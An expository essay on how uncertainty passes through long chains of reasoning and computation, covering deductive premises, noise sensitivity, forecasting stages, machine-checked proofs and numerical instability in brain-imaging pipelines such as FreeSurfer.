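In *On the Uncertainties Transmitted from Premises to Conclusions in Deductive Inferences*, Adams and Levine worked out when the sum of the premises' uncertainties is the best possible upper bound on the conclusion's uncertainty. They call a premise essential if the conclusion no longer follows without it. If every premise is essential, the conclusion's uncertainty can be as large as the sum (or 1, if the sum is larger). If some premises are not essential, the upper bound can be lower.

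For example, if three premises each have uncertainty 0.01, the expected number of false premises is 0.03. The conclusion that at least two of them are true fails only when two or more are false, which has probability at most 0.03/2, or 0.015. The bound for the conclusion that all three are true is 0.03.

Adams and Levine apply this to a telephone survey of 1,000 people, 629 of whom say they are Democrats. The answers entail that exactly 629 of the people are Democrats, but nobody should believe this, since a single wrong answer could make it false. "At least 600 are Democrats" is much safer, because it would still be true if 29 of the 629 answers were wrong.

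They also calculate a bound for a simpler survey in which all 1,000 people say they are Democrats and each answer has uncertainty 0.02. On average, 20 answers are wrong. The conclusion that more than 900 people are Democrats fails only if at least 100 answers are wrong, so its uncertainty is at most 20/100, or 0.2. This bound is much weaker than most people would expect. If the errors are independent, 100 wrong answers would be 18 standard deviations above the average, which has a negligible chance of happening.

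Most of our confidence in the survey therefore comes from assuming that the errors are independent, which does not follow from logic alone. This assumption could easily be false, since a badly worded question may mislead many people in the same way. Adams and Levine call an argument "deceptively deductive" if it is valid but its conclusion is probable only because of such an assumption.

Extra checks may help little if their errors are not independent. For example, a chain of nine comparisons can show that ten names refer to the same person. If each comparison has uncertainty 0.01, the conclusion's uncertainty is at most 0.09. Comparing all 45 pairs takes five times as much work but lowers this bound only to 0.05.

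### How often random errors change the answer

Adams's sum covers the worst case. *Noise Sensitivity of Boolean Functions and Applications to Percolation* (Benjamini, Kalai and Schramm, 1999) studies how often random errors change an answer. A Boolean function takes a list of yes/no inputs and returns a yes or a no. If each input is set by a fair coin toss and then flipped independently with a small probability ε, the function's noise sensitivity is the probability that its output changes.

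Parity, which asks whether the number of yes inputs is odd, is extremely sensitive. Flipping any one input changes it, so the output changes whenever the number of flips is odd. For n inputs, this has probability

½ (1 − (1 − 2ε)ⁿ)

With 100 inputs and a flip rate of 1 per cent, the probability that the output changes is 0.43, so we can infer very little about the old output from the new one.

Parities also give a formula for every other Boolean function. If 1 stands for yes and −1 for no, any Boolean function equals a weighted sum of parities of groups of its inputs, much as a musical sound is a sum of pure tones. The squares of the weights add up to 1, so each square is that group's share of the function. *Noise sensitivity of Boolean functions and percolation* (2011), a set of lectures, calls these shares the energy spectrum. Noise multiplies the contribution of a group of k inputs by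 (1 − 2ε)ᵏ on average. If Wₖ is the total share of all groups of size k, then

noise sensitivity = ½ (1 − sum over k of Wₖ (1 − 2ε)ᵏ)

A function is sensitive to noise if most of its Fourier weight is on large sets of input variables, and stable if most of it is on small sets. O'Donnell's textbook *Analysis of Boolean Functions* gives the full theory.

A majority vote is much less sensitive to noise than parity. With a very large number of inputs, a flip rate of 1 per cent changes the result with probability about 0.064. For a small flip rate ε, the probability is roughly (2/π)√ε. If n people vote by tossing coins, the winner's lead is typically around √n votes. Flipping 1 per cent of the votes typically moves the lead by about √n/5, because most flips cancel one another, so the result changes only if the vote was close.

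It would be tempting to compare a long argument with parity, since every input matters in both. But an argument with a hundred essential premises is more like a function that returns yes only if all hundred inputs are yes, and noise sensitivity gives a misleading picture of that function. Here are the probabilities of a changed output at a flip rate of 1 per cent:

| Function | Inputs set by coin tosses | Inputs all start as yes |
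|---|---|---|
| Copies a single input | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Majority of a very large number | 0.064 | practically 0 |
| Parity of 100 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| Yes only if all 100 are yes | practically 0 | 0.63 |

The last function looks perfectly stable under random inputs because it nearly always returns no, with or without the noise. But someone who puts forward an argument thinks that all its premises are true, and when the input starts with every premise true, the noise removes the support for the conclusion 63 per cent of the time. Before using an average sensitivity, one should check that it covers the cases one cares about.

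The grounds for a conclusion rarely deserve equal weight, so a weighted vote can represent them better than a simple majority. Benjamini, Kalai and Schramm showed that if each vote is flipped with probability ε, the outcome of a weighted vote changes with probability at most a constant times ε to the power ¼, and they asked for the best exponent. Peres, in *Noise Stability of Weighted Majority*, improved the bound to a constant times √ε. For small ε the bound is about 0.8√ε, or 0.08 when ε is 1 per cent, which is only about 26 per cent above the figure for a simple majority. It holds for any number of voters and any weights.

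So unequal weights cannot make a vote much more fragile than a simple majority. Under the "majority is stablest" theorem, which *Noise Stability of Ranked Choice Voting* (2022) uses to study elections, a simple majority of a large number of inputs is also the most stable of the rules that favour neither answer and give no single input much influence. Rules that let a few inputs dominate can be more stable.

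Combining many pieces of weak evidence can give strong support for a conclusion. If 101 independent witnesses are each right 60 per cent of the time, their majority is right about 98 per cent of the time. A conclusion that needed all 101 to be right would have almost no support. But if the witnesses all relied on the same newspaper report, they would not be independent, and their agreement would add no evidence beyond the report itself.

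### Premises that are only approximately true

So far, we have treated each premise as either true or false, but a measured premise can be false and still nearly true. "The plank is 2 metres long" is almost certainly false if taken exactly, since the plank might be 2.0003 metres long. Its uncertainty is then close to 1, so Adams's sum puts no useful limit on the uncertainty of the conclusion. We need a guarantee that nearly true premises give a nearly true conclusion, and validity does not provide one. For example, if each of 101 planks is exactly as long as the one before, it follows that the last is as long as the first. But if each matches the one before only to within a millimetre, the last may be 10 centimetres longer than the first.

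The error in the planks has a limit, but the French physicist Pierre Duhem gave a more troubling example in *The Aim and Structure of Physical Theory* (1906), based on a theorem that the mathematician Jacques Hadamard had published in 1898. A small object slides without friction over a curved surface, and the only force on it is the one that keeps it on the surface. It follows a geodesic, the straightest path the surface allows. Duhem pictured the surface as the forehead of a bull whose horns and ears stretch to infinity. Some geodesics wind around the horns forever without going far away, while others eventually go off along a horn and never come back.

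An exact starting point and direction determine the whole path, so one can in principle deduce whether the object will stay or escape. But Hadamard showed that every direction that leads to staying has others arbitrarily close to it that lead to escape. A measurement only narrows the direction to a small range, and if the object is going to stay, that range always includes directions in which it would escape. So nobody can use the deduction to predict that the object will stay, however good the instruments are. Duhem concluded that the deduction is useless to a physicist, though a mathematician can find no fault in it.

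The difficulty affects only the prediction that the object will never escape. If the object is going to escape, all directions close enough to its own also lead to escape, so a sufficiently precise measurement can establish that it will. The difficulty also differs from the error growth in Lorenz's weather model, where a better measurement always extends the forecast somewhat. Duhem's question is about the whole future, so a longer but still finite forecast does not answer it.

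Duhem thought that before using a mathematical deduction, a physicist must prove that the conclusion is exactly true if the premises are, and also that it is approximately true if the premises are only approximately true. A moderate condition number or Lipschitz constant can supply the second proof. No such proof is possible for the prediction that the object on Duhem's surface will stay.

### Is it fair to distrust long chains?

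Multiplying the probabilities of independent premises gives a lower limit for the conclusion's probability, not an estimate, because a conclusion can be true even if a premise is false. Dullard may be lecturing even if the notice was wrong about Bright. If there is a 0.37 probability that all of a hundred independent premises are true, and the conclusion has an even chance of being true when at least one is false, the conclusion's probability is 0.37 + 0.63 × 0.5, or about 0.68.

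In *The multiple stage fallacy*, Yudkowsky accuses forecasters of a similar mistake. In August 2015, the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican nomination, and put his chance at 2 per cent. Trump won the nomination. One surprising result is weak evidence against a forecast, since events with a 2 per cent chance sometimes happen, but Yudkowsky also objects to the method.

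His main objection is that each stage's probability should assume success at all the earlier stages. *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016), Kaufman's reply, quotes him suggesting that Silver had probably pictured the Trump of August 2015 going through the later stages. A Trump who had already got through several stages would have been a stronger candidate than Silver had thought. A forecaster may also list a stage as necessary when there is a way around it.

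People are also reluctant to give any stage a very high probability. The page *Multiple stage fallacy* notes that prediction markets gave Trump a 75 per cent chance of winning the nomination in late March 2016. This required roughly an 80 per cent chance of winning enough delegates and then a 90 per cent chance of getting through the convention, figures that might have sounded overconfident on their own. The error from underestimating each stage grows quickly with the number of stages. If ten stages each have a 95 per cent chance, the overall chance is 60 per cent, but a cautious forecaster who puts each at 80 per cent gets 11 per cent.

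At the end of *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, Yudkowsky advises against this style of reasoning altogether, which seems too strong. The multiplication rule is a theorem of probability, provided that each factor is conditional on the earlier stages, and writing the stages down lets other people find the wrong estimate. The opposite mistake is just as easy to make. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* notes that listing many alternative routes to an event can make it look too likely. If ten independent routes are each given a 10 per cent chance, the event's probability comes to 65 per cent, but if the true chance of each is 2 per cent, it is only 18 per cent.

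Karnofsky (2014), in *Sequence thinking vs. cluster thinking*, objects to relying on a single chain of reasoning at all. Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, calls it "sequence thinking" to break a decision into questions, take the best guess on each and accept whatever follows. "Cluster thinking" weighs the conclusions of several perspectives and gives less weight to the more uncertain ones. He compares a charity that vaccinates children with one that funds research towards space colonisation. A chain of guesses about the far future might make the research look thousands of times better, and a single bad guess could account for the whole difference. A cluster thinker limits how much any one uncertain argument can count, so the bad guess affects the decision less.

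Pooling perspectives this way resembles a weighted vote and has the same weakness, because perspectives that share a mistaken assumption do not correct one another. Some readers also found the proposal too abstract to apply, and thought the estimate that produced the absurd result should itself be fixed. Karnofsky concedes that people who rely on sequence thinking, though often naive about unfamiliar subjects, eventually reach a deeper understanding than cluster thinkers do. His case for pooling still seems good for practical decisions under great uncertainty, because a conclusion is safer if it does not depend on any single guess.

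### What a machine-checked proof removes

In mathematics, weak arguments don't add up to a proof, however many there are, so a long proof is reliable only if each step is nearly certain. A written proof with 1,000 steps, each independently correct with probability 0.999, has a 37 per cent chance of containing no error. A proof assistant can remove almost all of this risk. A person or an AI system writes the theorem and its proof in a formal language such as Lean, and a program checks that every step follows from the rules. A long proof is then no more doubtful than a short one, apart from a small chance of a fault in the checker.

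A proof checker cannot test whether the premises are true. If a theorem assumes that a steel cable can carry 10 tonnes, a formal proof leaves that figure as doubtful as the measurement behind it. If the premises contradict one another, every conclusion follows from them, and the checker will accept a proof of any conclusion.

The formal statement may also fail to express what its author meant. In Lean, subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so 3 − 5 is 0. The equation n − 5 = 0 therefore has six natural-number solutions, 0 through 5, and Lean accepts a correct proof of this. Such errors are common enough that *Formal Conjectures*, a public library of formally stated problems, invites contributors to fix "misformalisations".

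A release by the AI company OpenAI illustrates both the benefit and the limits. On 6 October 2026, it published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* describes Lean versions of "many of the proofs". The manuscripts form 372 families of related results and came from an evaluation with roughly 4,000 problems, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42 per cent of the main results had a Lean version.

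OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts a day later. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) traces all three withdrawals to one sign error, which invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that the company also revised fourteen other manuscripts, with changes including repaired proofs and corrected claims.

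One day of scrutiny is far too little to establish whether the error rate is as low as three withdrawals out of 722 would suggest. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable and some of the proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is concerned about the results without a Lean version, which are more than half of the total. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at thirty manuscripts in his own field, number theory. Seven seemed relevant to him, and only one had a formal verification.

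A correct Lean version of a proof does not guarantee that the written proof is correct. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a false proof of a true claim, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x ≥ −1. The proof factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which equals −1 at x = 0, while the original expression equals 1. They asked the model to write the argument in Lean, and it produced a correct proof with the right factors, (x + 1)(x − 1)². Anyone who saw only that Lean had accepted the proof might conclude that the written argument was sound.

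They found a similar mismatch in a proof that OpenAI announced in September 2026. The proof is meant to show that a solution to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can break down in finite time. One lemma in the paper bounds the first m derivatives of a function using m + 4 derivatives of another. The closest Lean results use m + 5, so they need a stronger assumption and prove less. Elsewhere, the Lean version reaches a different bound by a different argument.

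Bastounis and colleagues do not claim that the written proof is wrong. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen thinks that the Lean code reflects a genuine solution, and OpenAI considers it possible that its models found two distinct proofs. The theorem can therefore be established even though the proof in the paper remains unchecked. This matters to mathematicians who want to use the lemma, because Lean has verified only the weaker version.

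Bastounis and colleagues also argue that no program can translate all mathematical prose faithfully, because resolving its ambiguities is harder than the halting problem (deciding whether a program ever stops). This result concerns arbitrary texts, and an expert can still check a particular one. To trust a formally proved theorem, she needs to read its formal statement and the definitions behind it, which are usually much shorter than the proof. She still has to read the accompanying paper before trusting it, and Bastounis and colleagues recommend the same peer review for it as for any other.

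## Rounding noise in brain-imaging measurements

A brain-imaging pipeline is a long chain of approximate calculations, and nobody has a formula for how errors pass through all of them. Researchers therefore test its stability by processing the same scan on two computers, or by adding artificial rounding errors, and checking how much the measurements change.

### From a scan to a measurement

An MRI scan is a grid of small boxes called voxels, each about a millimetre across and with its own brightness. To measure the volume of a hippocampus or the thickness of the cortex from a scan, a pipeline such as FreeSurfer first corrects uneven brightness and removes the skull from the image. It then aligns the brain with a standard template, a step called registration. Linear registration uses twelve numbers to shift, rotate, stretch and shear the whole image. Non-linear registration warps the image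 locally, so that each part lies over the matching part of the template.

In segmentation, the program uses the alignment to give each voxel an anatomical label, and it estimates each structure's volume from the voxels with that structure's label. To measure cortical thickness, it fits one triangle mesh to the inner surface of the cortex and another to the outer surface, and takes the distance between them. A statistical program then compares the measurements between groups, such as patients and healthy people.

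Researchers compare two segmentations of a structure with the Dice coefficient, which is twice the number of voxels they share divided by the sum of their sizes. The coefficient is 1 if the segmentations are identical and 0 if they do not overlap. Two segmentations of 1,000 voxels each that share 900 have a Dice coefficient of 0.9, although their volumes are the same.

Salari, Kiar and colleagues (2020), in *File-based localization of numerical perturbations in data analysis pipelines*, looked for the steps at which differences arise. They processed brain scans of twenty people from the Human Connectome Project, a large open collection, under two releases of the Linux system CentOS. The first part of the pipeline, which prepares the scan, launches about 8,700 separate processes per person, and the second part, FreeSurfer, launches another 4,000. Whenever a process produced different files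 under the two systems, their software recorded it and replaced the second system's files with the first's before continuing. This let them distinguish the processes that created differences from those that only inherited them.

Most of the differences came from linear and non-linear registration. Within FreeSurfer, only the program that generates the surfaces created any, and only for ten of the twenty people. But when the early differences ran through the pipeline, they spread widely. In most of the 44 regions that FreeSurfer labelled, the Dice coefficient between the two segmentations was below 0.9 for some people.

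Registration is vulnerable because it is a search. The program tries an alignment, scores the mismatch between the image and the template, adjusts the alignment and repeats this until the score stops improving. Near the best alignment, the score is almost flat. If d is the distance from the best alignment, in units chosen so that moving by 1 doubles the mismatch, the score is roughly

best score × (1 + d²)

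A relative rounding error of ε in the score hides any improvement smaller than ε, so a search that only compares scores can find the best alignment to within about √ε. In single precision, ε is about 0.00000006 and √ε is about 0.00024, so the search loses half of its digits. Later steps can then magnify the error.

The score can also have several dips, because a folded brain may match the template fairly well in more than one position. A tiny change early on can lead a registration program to a different dip, whereas the method for finding the square root of 2 reaches the same answer from every positive guess. FSL and ANTs first align a blurred image at a resolution of 8 millimetres, then refine the alignment at 4, 2 and 1. As *Numerical Uncertainty in Linear Registration* points out, this works only if the best position at a coarse scale is close to the best position at the next scale, which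 may not be the case.

Surface fitting is the same kind of search: the program moves each mesh until it follows a boundary in the image. Thickness is the distance between two of these meshes, so it is more sensitive to small shifts. If the cortex is 2.5 millimetres thick, moving one surface by 0.1 millimetres changes the thickness by 4 per cent.

### The same software on different machines

Gronenschild and colleagues took their thirty scans from ten patients with psychotic disorder, ten siblings of such patients and ten healthy people. They changed one condition at a time. Running eight copies of FreeSurfer at once made no difference, and all the Macintosh computers gave identical results under the same operating system. Moving from a Macintosh to a Hewlett-Packard workstation changed the volumes by 3.4 to 4.3 per cent on average, about as much as changing the Macintosh operating system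 did. The workstation comparison does not isolate the effect of the hardware, because the Hewlett-Packard machine ran Linux and a 64-bit build of FreeSurfer, while the Macintoshes ran a 32-bit build.

These averages ignore whether a volume went up or down. When the signs were kept, increases and decreases nearly cancelled, and the average change across brain structures after an operating-system update was less than 0.3 per cent. After correcting for the number of tests, Gronenschild and colleagues found no significant change in any of the roughly 180 volumes when they changed the operating system or the workstation. A few of the 68 cortical thicknesses changed significantly under the two older versions of FreeSurfer, but none did under version 5.0.0.

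Changing from an older version of FreeSurfer to 5.0.0, by contrast, significantly shifted about a quarter of the volumes under a strict correction for multiple tests, and about half under a milder one. We should expect this if a new method moves many measurements in a consistent direction while rounding mostly adds scatter. Updating the operating system halfway through a study will mainly make the data noisier, but updating FreeSurfer may create a difference between early and late participants that comes from the software rather than their brains. Gronenschild and colleagues advise against both kinds of update unless the laboratory reprocesses all its scans. This is sensible even for the operating system, since thirty people are too few to rule out small consistent shifts.

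Glatard and colleagues traced such differences to their source by running the same compiled programs on two Linux clusters whose mathematical libraries dated from 2006 and 2013. For 150 people, FSL's skull-removal program gave identical results on both clusters. Its program for separating grey matter, white matter and fluid gave slightly different results for everyone, with an average Dice coefficient of 0.9997. For the program that outlines small structures deep in the brain, only 286 of 2,250 outlines were identical. Most of its Dice coefficients were near 0.99, but the lowest was 0.59.

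They then recorded the program's calls to the mathematical library for one randomly chosen person. The two systems agreed exactly for the first 43 million calls, but then the single-precision cosine function returned values that differed in one bit. Before the 44-millionth call, the two runs were no longer calling the same functions in the same order. This is likely because the program rounds certain numbers up or down to a whole number to decide how many times to repeat a step, so a tiny difference near a rounding threshold can change the number of repetitions.

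In functional MRI, which records a series of images to follow brain activity, the results differed between the two systems for 12 of 37 people. These were exactly the people whose images differed after the program had corrected for head movement. The corrections disagreed by less than a hundred-thousandth of a millimetre in position and less than a tenth of a degree in rotation, but a later step that rescales the brightness greatly enlarged the differences. However, the program also picks a new random seed for every run by default, and changing the seed altered the results about as much as changing the system did, so users already had that much noise in their results even if they never updated anything.

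### Monte Carlo arithmetic

Comparing two operating systems gives only two results per scan, and there are only so many operating systems to try. Monte Carlo arithmetic can produce as many results as a researcher has time for. It replaces a number x inside the program with

inexact(x) = x + 2^(e − t) ξ

Here e is the exponent of x, so the size of x lies between 2^(e − 1) and 2^e. The virtual precision t is the number of bits the experimenter wants to treat as reliable, and ξ is a random number between −½ and ½, drawn again each time. If x is 2.5, then e is 2. With t set to 53, the noise is at most 2⁻⁵², or about 0.0000000000000002, the largest error ordinary double-precision rounding can make for a number of that size.

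In the most common version, called random rounding, the program adds this noise to the result of an operation before rounding it. If the exact result lies a quarter of the way from one floating-point number to the next, the program rounds up a quarter of the time and down the rest of the time, so the errors average out to zero. Another version adds the noise to the inputs of an operation, which helps to expose cancellation, and the full version adds it to both the inputs and the result.

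The researcher runs the program several times on the same scan and calculates the mean μ and standard deviation σ of each output. The number of significant digits is

−log₁₀(σ / |μ|)

Suppose ten runs give a mean thickness of 2.50 millimetres for a patch of cortex, with a standard deviation of 0.02. Then σ/μ is 0.008, and the measurement has about 2.1 significant digits. If the program prints 2.4837, the third digit is doubtful and the last two are noise. Using a base-2 logarithm instead gives about 7.0 significant bits.

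One standard deviation is a lenient threshold, since about a third of runs fall further than that from the mean. If we require 95 per cent of runs to agree, we use 1.96σ, and the count drops to 1.8 digits. *A numerical variability approach to results stability tests* also subtracts an allowance for estimating σ from a limited number of runs.

A difference can have far fewer significant digits than the measurements behind it. If the same patch of cortex is 2.50 millimetres thick in one scan and 2.45 in another, each with a standard deviation of 0.02 and independent errors, the difference is 0.05 with a standard deviation of about 0.028, so it has only about a quarter of a significant digit. Studies of disease usually depend on differences like this.

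The method is slow because stable estimates typically take at least ten runs, and existing tools make each run of a neural network 10 to 1,000 times slower (Gonzalez-Pepe, Akhaddar and colleagues, 2026, *Fuzzy PyTorch*). The tool introduced in that paper was 5 to 60 times faster than a leading alternative. The researchers had to leave a few functions unperturbed, including the one that finds the position of the largest number in a list, because perturbing them gave erroneous results. An experiment that perturbs the wrong functions can therefore create instability that ordinary rounding would not cause.

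Salari, Chatelain and colleagues (2021), in *Accurate simulation of operating system updates in neuroimaging using Monte-Carlo arithmetic*, used a method that needs less computation. They supposed that operating-system updates affect results mainly through functions such as logarithms and exponentials, so they added noise only to the outputs of those functions. This increased the running time from 69 minutes to 93. Using scans of twenty people, they compared three perturbed runs with ordinary runs under three Linux systems. For fifteen of the twenty, they found no significant difference between the two patterns of lost precision, which is good evidence that the artificial noise is realistic.

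After alignment, but before FreeSurfer had measured anything, an average of only 7.76 of the 24 bits in each voxel's brightness were significant, or about 2.3 decimal digits.

Storing numbers more precisely in the critical parts of a pipeline, as Glatard and colleagues had suggested, may not help much. When Salari and colleagues varied the virtual precision t, the match with the real operating systems hardly changed between 21 and 53 bits. They concluded that the pipeline could use single precision throughout without making its results less precise.

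The experiment does not settle this, however, because about 12 per cent of the function calls were in single precision, and the noise in those calls stayed at the 24-bit level while t rose from 24 to 53. That noise alone could explain why the results stopped improving. A better test would be to convert those functions to double precision and check whether the results regain the lost bits.

### Stable alignments can still be wrong

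Registration is the source of much of the noise, so it is worth knowing how far a perturbed alignment moves. *Numerical Uncertainty in Linear Registration* measured this in 50 people with Parkinson's disease and 50 healthy people, with ten perturbed runs per scan. It combined the shift and rotation of each alignment into one distance:

displacement = ‖shift‖ + 50 × (π/180) × ‖rotation‖

The shift is in millimetres and the rotation in degrees. The 50 is roughly the radius of a brain in millimetres, so a one-degree rotation counts as 0.87 millimetres. The table gives the standard deviation of this distance for a typical person and the number of unperturbed alignments that failed a visual check. That number depended on which of two templates the program used.

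| Program | Median spread across perturbed runs | Ordinary alignments that failed, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| SPM | 0.0000000017 mm | 26 or 15 |
| FSL | 0.05 mm | 5 or 6 |
| ANTs | 0.07 mm | 2 |

The medians were small, but with FSL and ANTs the spread for some people exceeded 0.2 millimetres, which researchers would treat as substantial movement if the patient had caused it. In several cases it exceeded 1 millimetre, the width of a voxel in the template.

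SPM's stability may come from its penalty on alignments that would imply an unusual head size or shape, which steers the search away from bad solutions. Although SPM was the most stable of the three programs, it failed the visual check far more often than the other two, so stability alone would have been a poor basis for choosing among them. These figures come from one SPM function and one dataset, so they do not show that SPM is a bad program in general.

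The perturbed runs helped find failures, because bad alignments tended to vary more across them than good ones from the same program. A variability cut-off that 95 per cent of good alignments would pass caught 60 to 73 per cent of SPM's failures, depending on the template, and both of ANTs's failures with each template. This could reduce visual checking, though it would miss a bad alignment that came out the same in every run.

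The spread did not differ significantly between people with Parkinson's disease and healthy people. This is some evidence that researchers can measure a program's stability on healthy volunteers and apply the result to patients, but with 50 people in each group, the study could have missed a modest difference.

### Telling a new method from noise

The size of the rounding noise is also useful for testing software updates. If a new version of a program changes a result by less than rounding does, the change probably doesn't matter. *A numerical variability approach to results stability tests* turned this idea into a test for fMRIPrep, a popular program that prepares brain scans for analysis. The test uses thirty perturbed runs of a reference version to find the mean μ and standard deviation σ of each voxel's brightness. For a new version that gives brightness x, it computes

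z = (x − μ) / σ

A large z, positive or negative, means that rounding is unlikely to explain the change. An image has around a million voxels, so the test applies a strict correction for the number of comparisons and rejects the new version if even one voxel is still out of range.

With version 20.2.1 as the reference, the test accepted versions 20.2.0 to 20.2.4 for all eight people in the study and rejected every version from 20.2.5 onwards. The researchers then asked the developers and learned that version 20.2.5 had changed how the program resamples segmentations onto a new grid.

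The test has two weaknesses. To accept the reference version's own perturbed results, it usually needed the images to be blurred over about 15 millimetres. Analysts rarely blur by more than 8, so the test could miss small local changes. It also allows the largest differences where the program is least stable, because a large σ makes z small. In this study, the average number of significant bits ranged from 2.5 to 8.5 out of 12. A developer who used the test to approve updates would still need to find out why some scans had so few significant bits.

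### Brain networks and single patients

Kiar, Chatelain and colleagues (2021), in *Numerical uncertainty in analytical pipelines lead to impactful variability in brain networks*, studied connectomes, which are maps of the connections between brain regions, with each connection weighted by its strength. They took two scanning sessions from each of 25 people and split each session's data in two, which gave 100 samples. For each combination of sample, processing pipeline (two) and kind of noise (two), they made twenty perturbed connectomes and one unperturbed one, for a total of 100 × 2 × 2 × 21 = 8,400.

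One kind of noise, which Kiar and colleagues call dense, affected operations throughout the pipeline. The other, called sparse, affected only a few software libraries but did more damage. With sparse noise, the connection weights had no more than three significant digits on average, whereas dense noise left many of them accurate to nearly all of their 15.7 digits. Kiar and colleagues suggest that when every operation is slightly noisy, most of the errors offset one another, while a few isolated errors have nothing to offset them and can affect more of the later calculations. An update to one library resembles the sparse case more closely, so the greater loss of precision may be the more realistic result.

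They repeated the exercise on one scan from each of 100 other people and calculated summary statistics of each person's network. With sparse noise, none of these statistics had more than five significant digits, and several had less than one. But the distribution of each statistic across the group did not differ significantly between the two kinds of noise. A researcher could reasonably use such a distribution to describe a population, but using one statistic from one run to diagnose a patient would be much riskier.

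Kiar and colleagues also trained a simple classifier to tell from a connectome whether a person had a high or low body mass index. Its accuracy ranged from 52.0 to 71.6 per cent, depending on which perturbed connectomes they used. The lower figure is about what guessing would achieve, and the upper one is better than the result from the ordinary connectomes. A laboratory that processes each scan once gets one figure from this range and can't tell where in the range it falls. The range exaggerates the typical variation because it runs from the worst result to the best. The range was about as wide with dense noise, which had barely changed many of the connectomes, so the classifier probably accounts for much of the sensitivity.

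This kind of variation is easily confused with the better-known variation that comes from researchers' choice of methods. In 2020, seventy research teams reported widely inconsistent findings from a single functional-MRI dataset, which each team had analyzed using its own methods. Kiar and colleagues think software instability probably contributed, but because the methods also differed, comparing the teams' results can't show how much.

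### When noise changes a clinical conclusion

In *The practical impact of numerical variability on structural MRI measures*, Chatelain, Sokolowski and colleagues (2026) modified FreeSurfer to simulate the differences between computing environments. They examined how the resulting numerical noise could affect the group differences and links with clinical measures reported in research on Parkinson's disease. *Uncertain but Useful*, which shares two authors with this preprint, summarises the finding as showing that numerical noise could change clinical conclusions from positive to negative or vice versa. This is a real risk, but the finding doesn't establish that such changes are common.

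Chatelain and colleagues introduced the Numerical-Population Variability Ratio to judge the risk. It compares the variation that comes from the computation with the variation between people. The simplest ratio of this kind is

r = σ_num / σ_pop

where σ_num is the standard deviation of one person's measurement across perturbed runs and σ_pop is the standard deviation across people.

To compare n patients with n healthy people, a researcher calculates t by dividing the difference between the group means by its standard error, σ_pop√(2/n). If rounding errors are independent from person to person, they give the difference between the means a standard deviation of σ_num√(2/n). Dividing this by the standard error gives r = σ_num/σ_pop, so rounding noise moves t by about r, however many people are in the study.

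Suppose that r is 0.2 and each group has 50 people, so a result is significant when t is above about 1.98. If t averages 2.1 across perturbed runs, it falls below the threshold in 27 per cent of them. If it averages 4, it almost never does. When there is a real difference between the groups, a larger study makes t less likely to fall below the threshold, because t grows with the square root of n while the noise in t stays the same size. But some studies of any size will have a t near the threshold, and for those a change of operating system can determine whether the researchers report a finding.

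The calculation also shows that the danger is greater when a laboratory processes all its patients on one computer and all its healthy volunteers on another, because any consistent shift between the computers adds directly to the difference between the groups. That shift does not shrink as the study grows, so a false finding can look more convincing with every person added. Processing everyone on one computer avoids this problem but does not remove the random part of the noise.

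### Do neural networks do better?

FreeSurfer runs a new search for each scan. A trained neural network applies the same fixed series of multiplications, additions and comparisons to every scan, so there is no search for rounding errors to misdirect. In *Numerical Uncertainty of Convolutional Neural Networks Inference for Structural Brain MRI Analysis* (2023), Gonzalez Pepe, Sivakolunthu and colleagues tested whether this makes networks more stable, using scans from just over thirty people, each scanned at a different site.

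The networks were clearly more stable than FreeSurfer. Images aligned by SynthMorph, a registration network, had 19.6 significant bits out of 24 on average, compared with 13.4 for FreeSurfer. FastSurfer's segmentations had an average Dice coefficient of 0.99 across perturbed runs, compared with 0.92 for FreeSurfer, and it was significantly more stable in 31 of 35 regions. The test was also more severe for the networks, because the researchers perturbed all their operations but only the mathematical library in FreeSurfer. Perturbation lengthened a FastSurfer run from half an hour to more than two weeks, so the researchers did only four perturbed runs per person. They also merged all the cortical labels into a left and a right cortex, so the comparison provides little information about individual cortical regions.

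A trained network doesn't need to search because its developers did that during training, when they adjusted millions of numbers to fit the examples. Gonzalez Pepe and colleagues predicted that training would be about as unstable as FreeSurfer. Four of the five authors later tested this in *Uncertain but Useful* by training FastSurfer repeatedly with perturbed arithmetic and comparing the resulting networks on 32 people's scans.

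In every region of the cortex, the retrained networks' results varied more than those of perturbed FreeSurfer runs. In the deeper structures, they were significantly more variable in 12 of 33 regions and less variable in 3. Because the method was resource-intensive, the researchers had to stop training after ten passes through the data. At that point the networks' Dice scores were within 4 per cent of those of fully trained networks, and a check suggested that the pattern of variation was the same.

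These findings are compatible because they concern different stages. Laboratories that download the same trained copy of FastSurfer will get nearly the same segmentation of a given scan, even on different computers. This agreement is useful for sharing data, but it is not evidence that the network would draw the same boundaries if its developers trained it again, because every laboratory uses the result of the same training run.

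### Pooling perturbed runs

Differences between people are usually larger than the noise. In the scans that Salari and colleagues processed, images of different people differed about thirteen times as much as perturbed images of the same person, and the noise never caused one person's images to be confused with another's. This is reassuring for research that needs to tell people apart, but less so for research on disease, because the difference between a patient's brain and a healthy one may be much smaller than the difference between two healthy brains.

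Kiar and colleagues scored how well connectomes identify individuals, where 1 is perfect and 0.04 is chance. The score was 0.82 without noise and fell only to 0.77 and 0.75 in the two pipelines with sparse noise. Without noise, they could also tell a person's first scanning session from the second every time, although the brain was not expected to have changed. Sparse noise lowered the score for telling sessions apart from 1 to 0.88 and 0.85, where chance is 0.5. So the noise hid some of the unwanted differences between sessions while keeping most of the differences between people.

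They therefore recommend combining perturbed runs instead of relying on one. Averaging sixteen perturbed runs with independent errors would reduce the uncertainty of the thickness measurement in the invented example from 0.02 to 0.005 millimetres.

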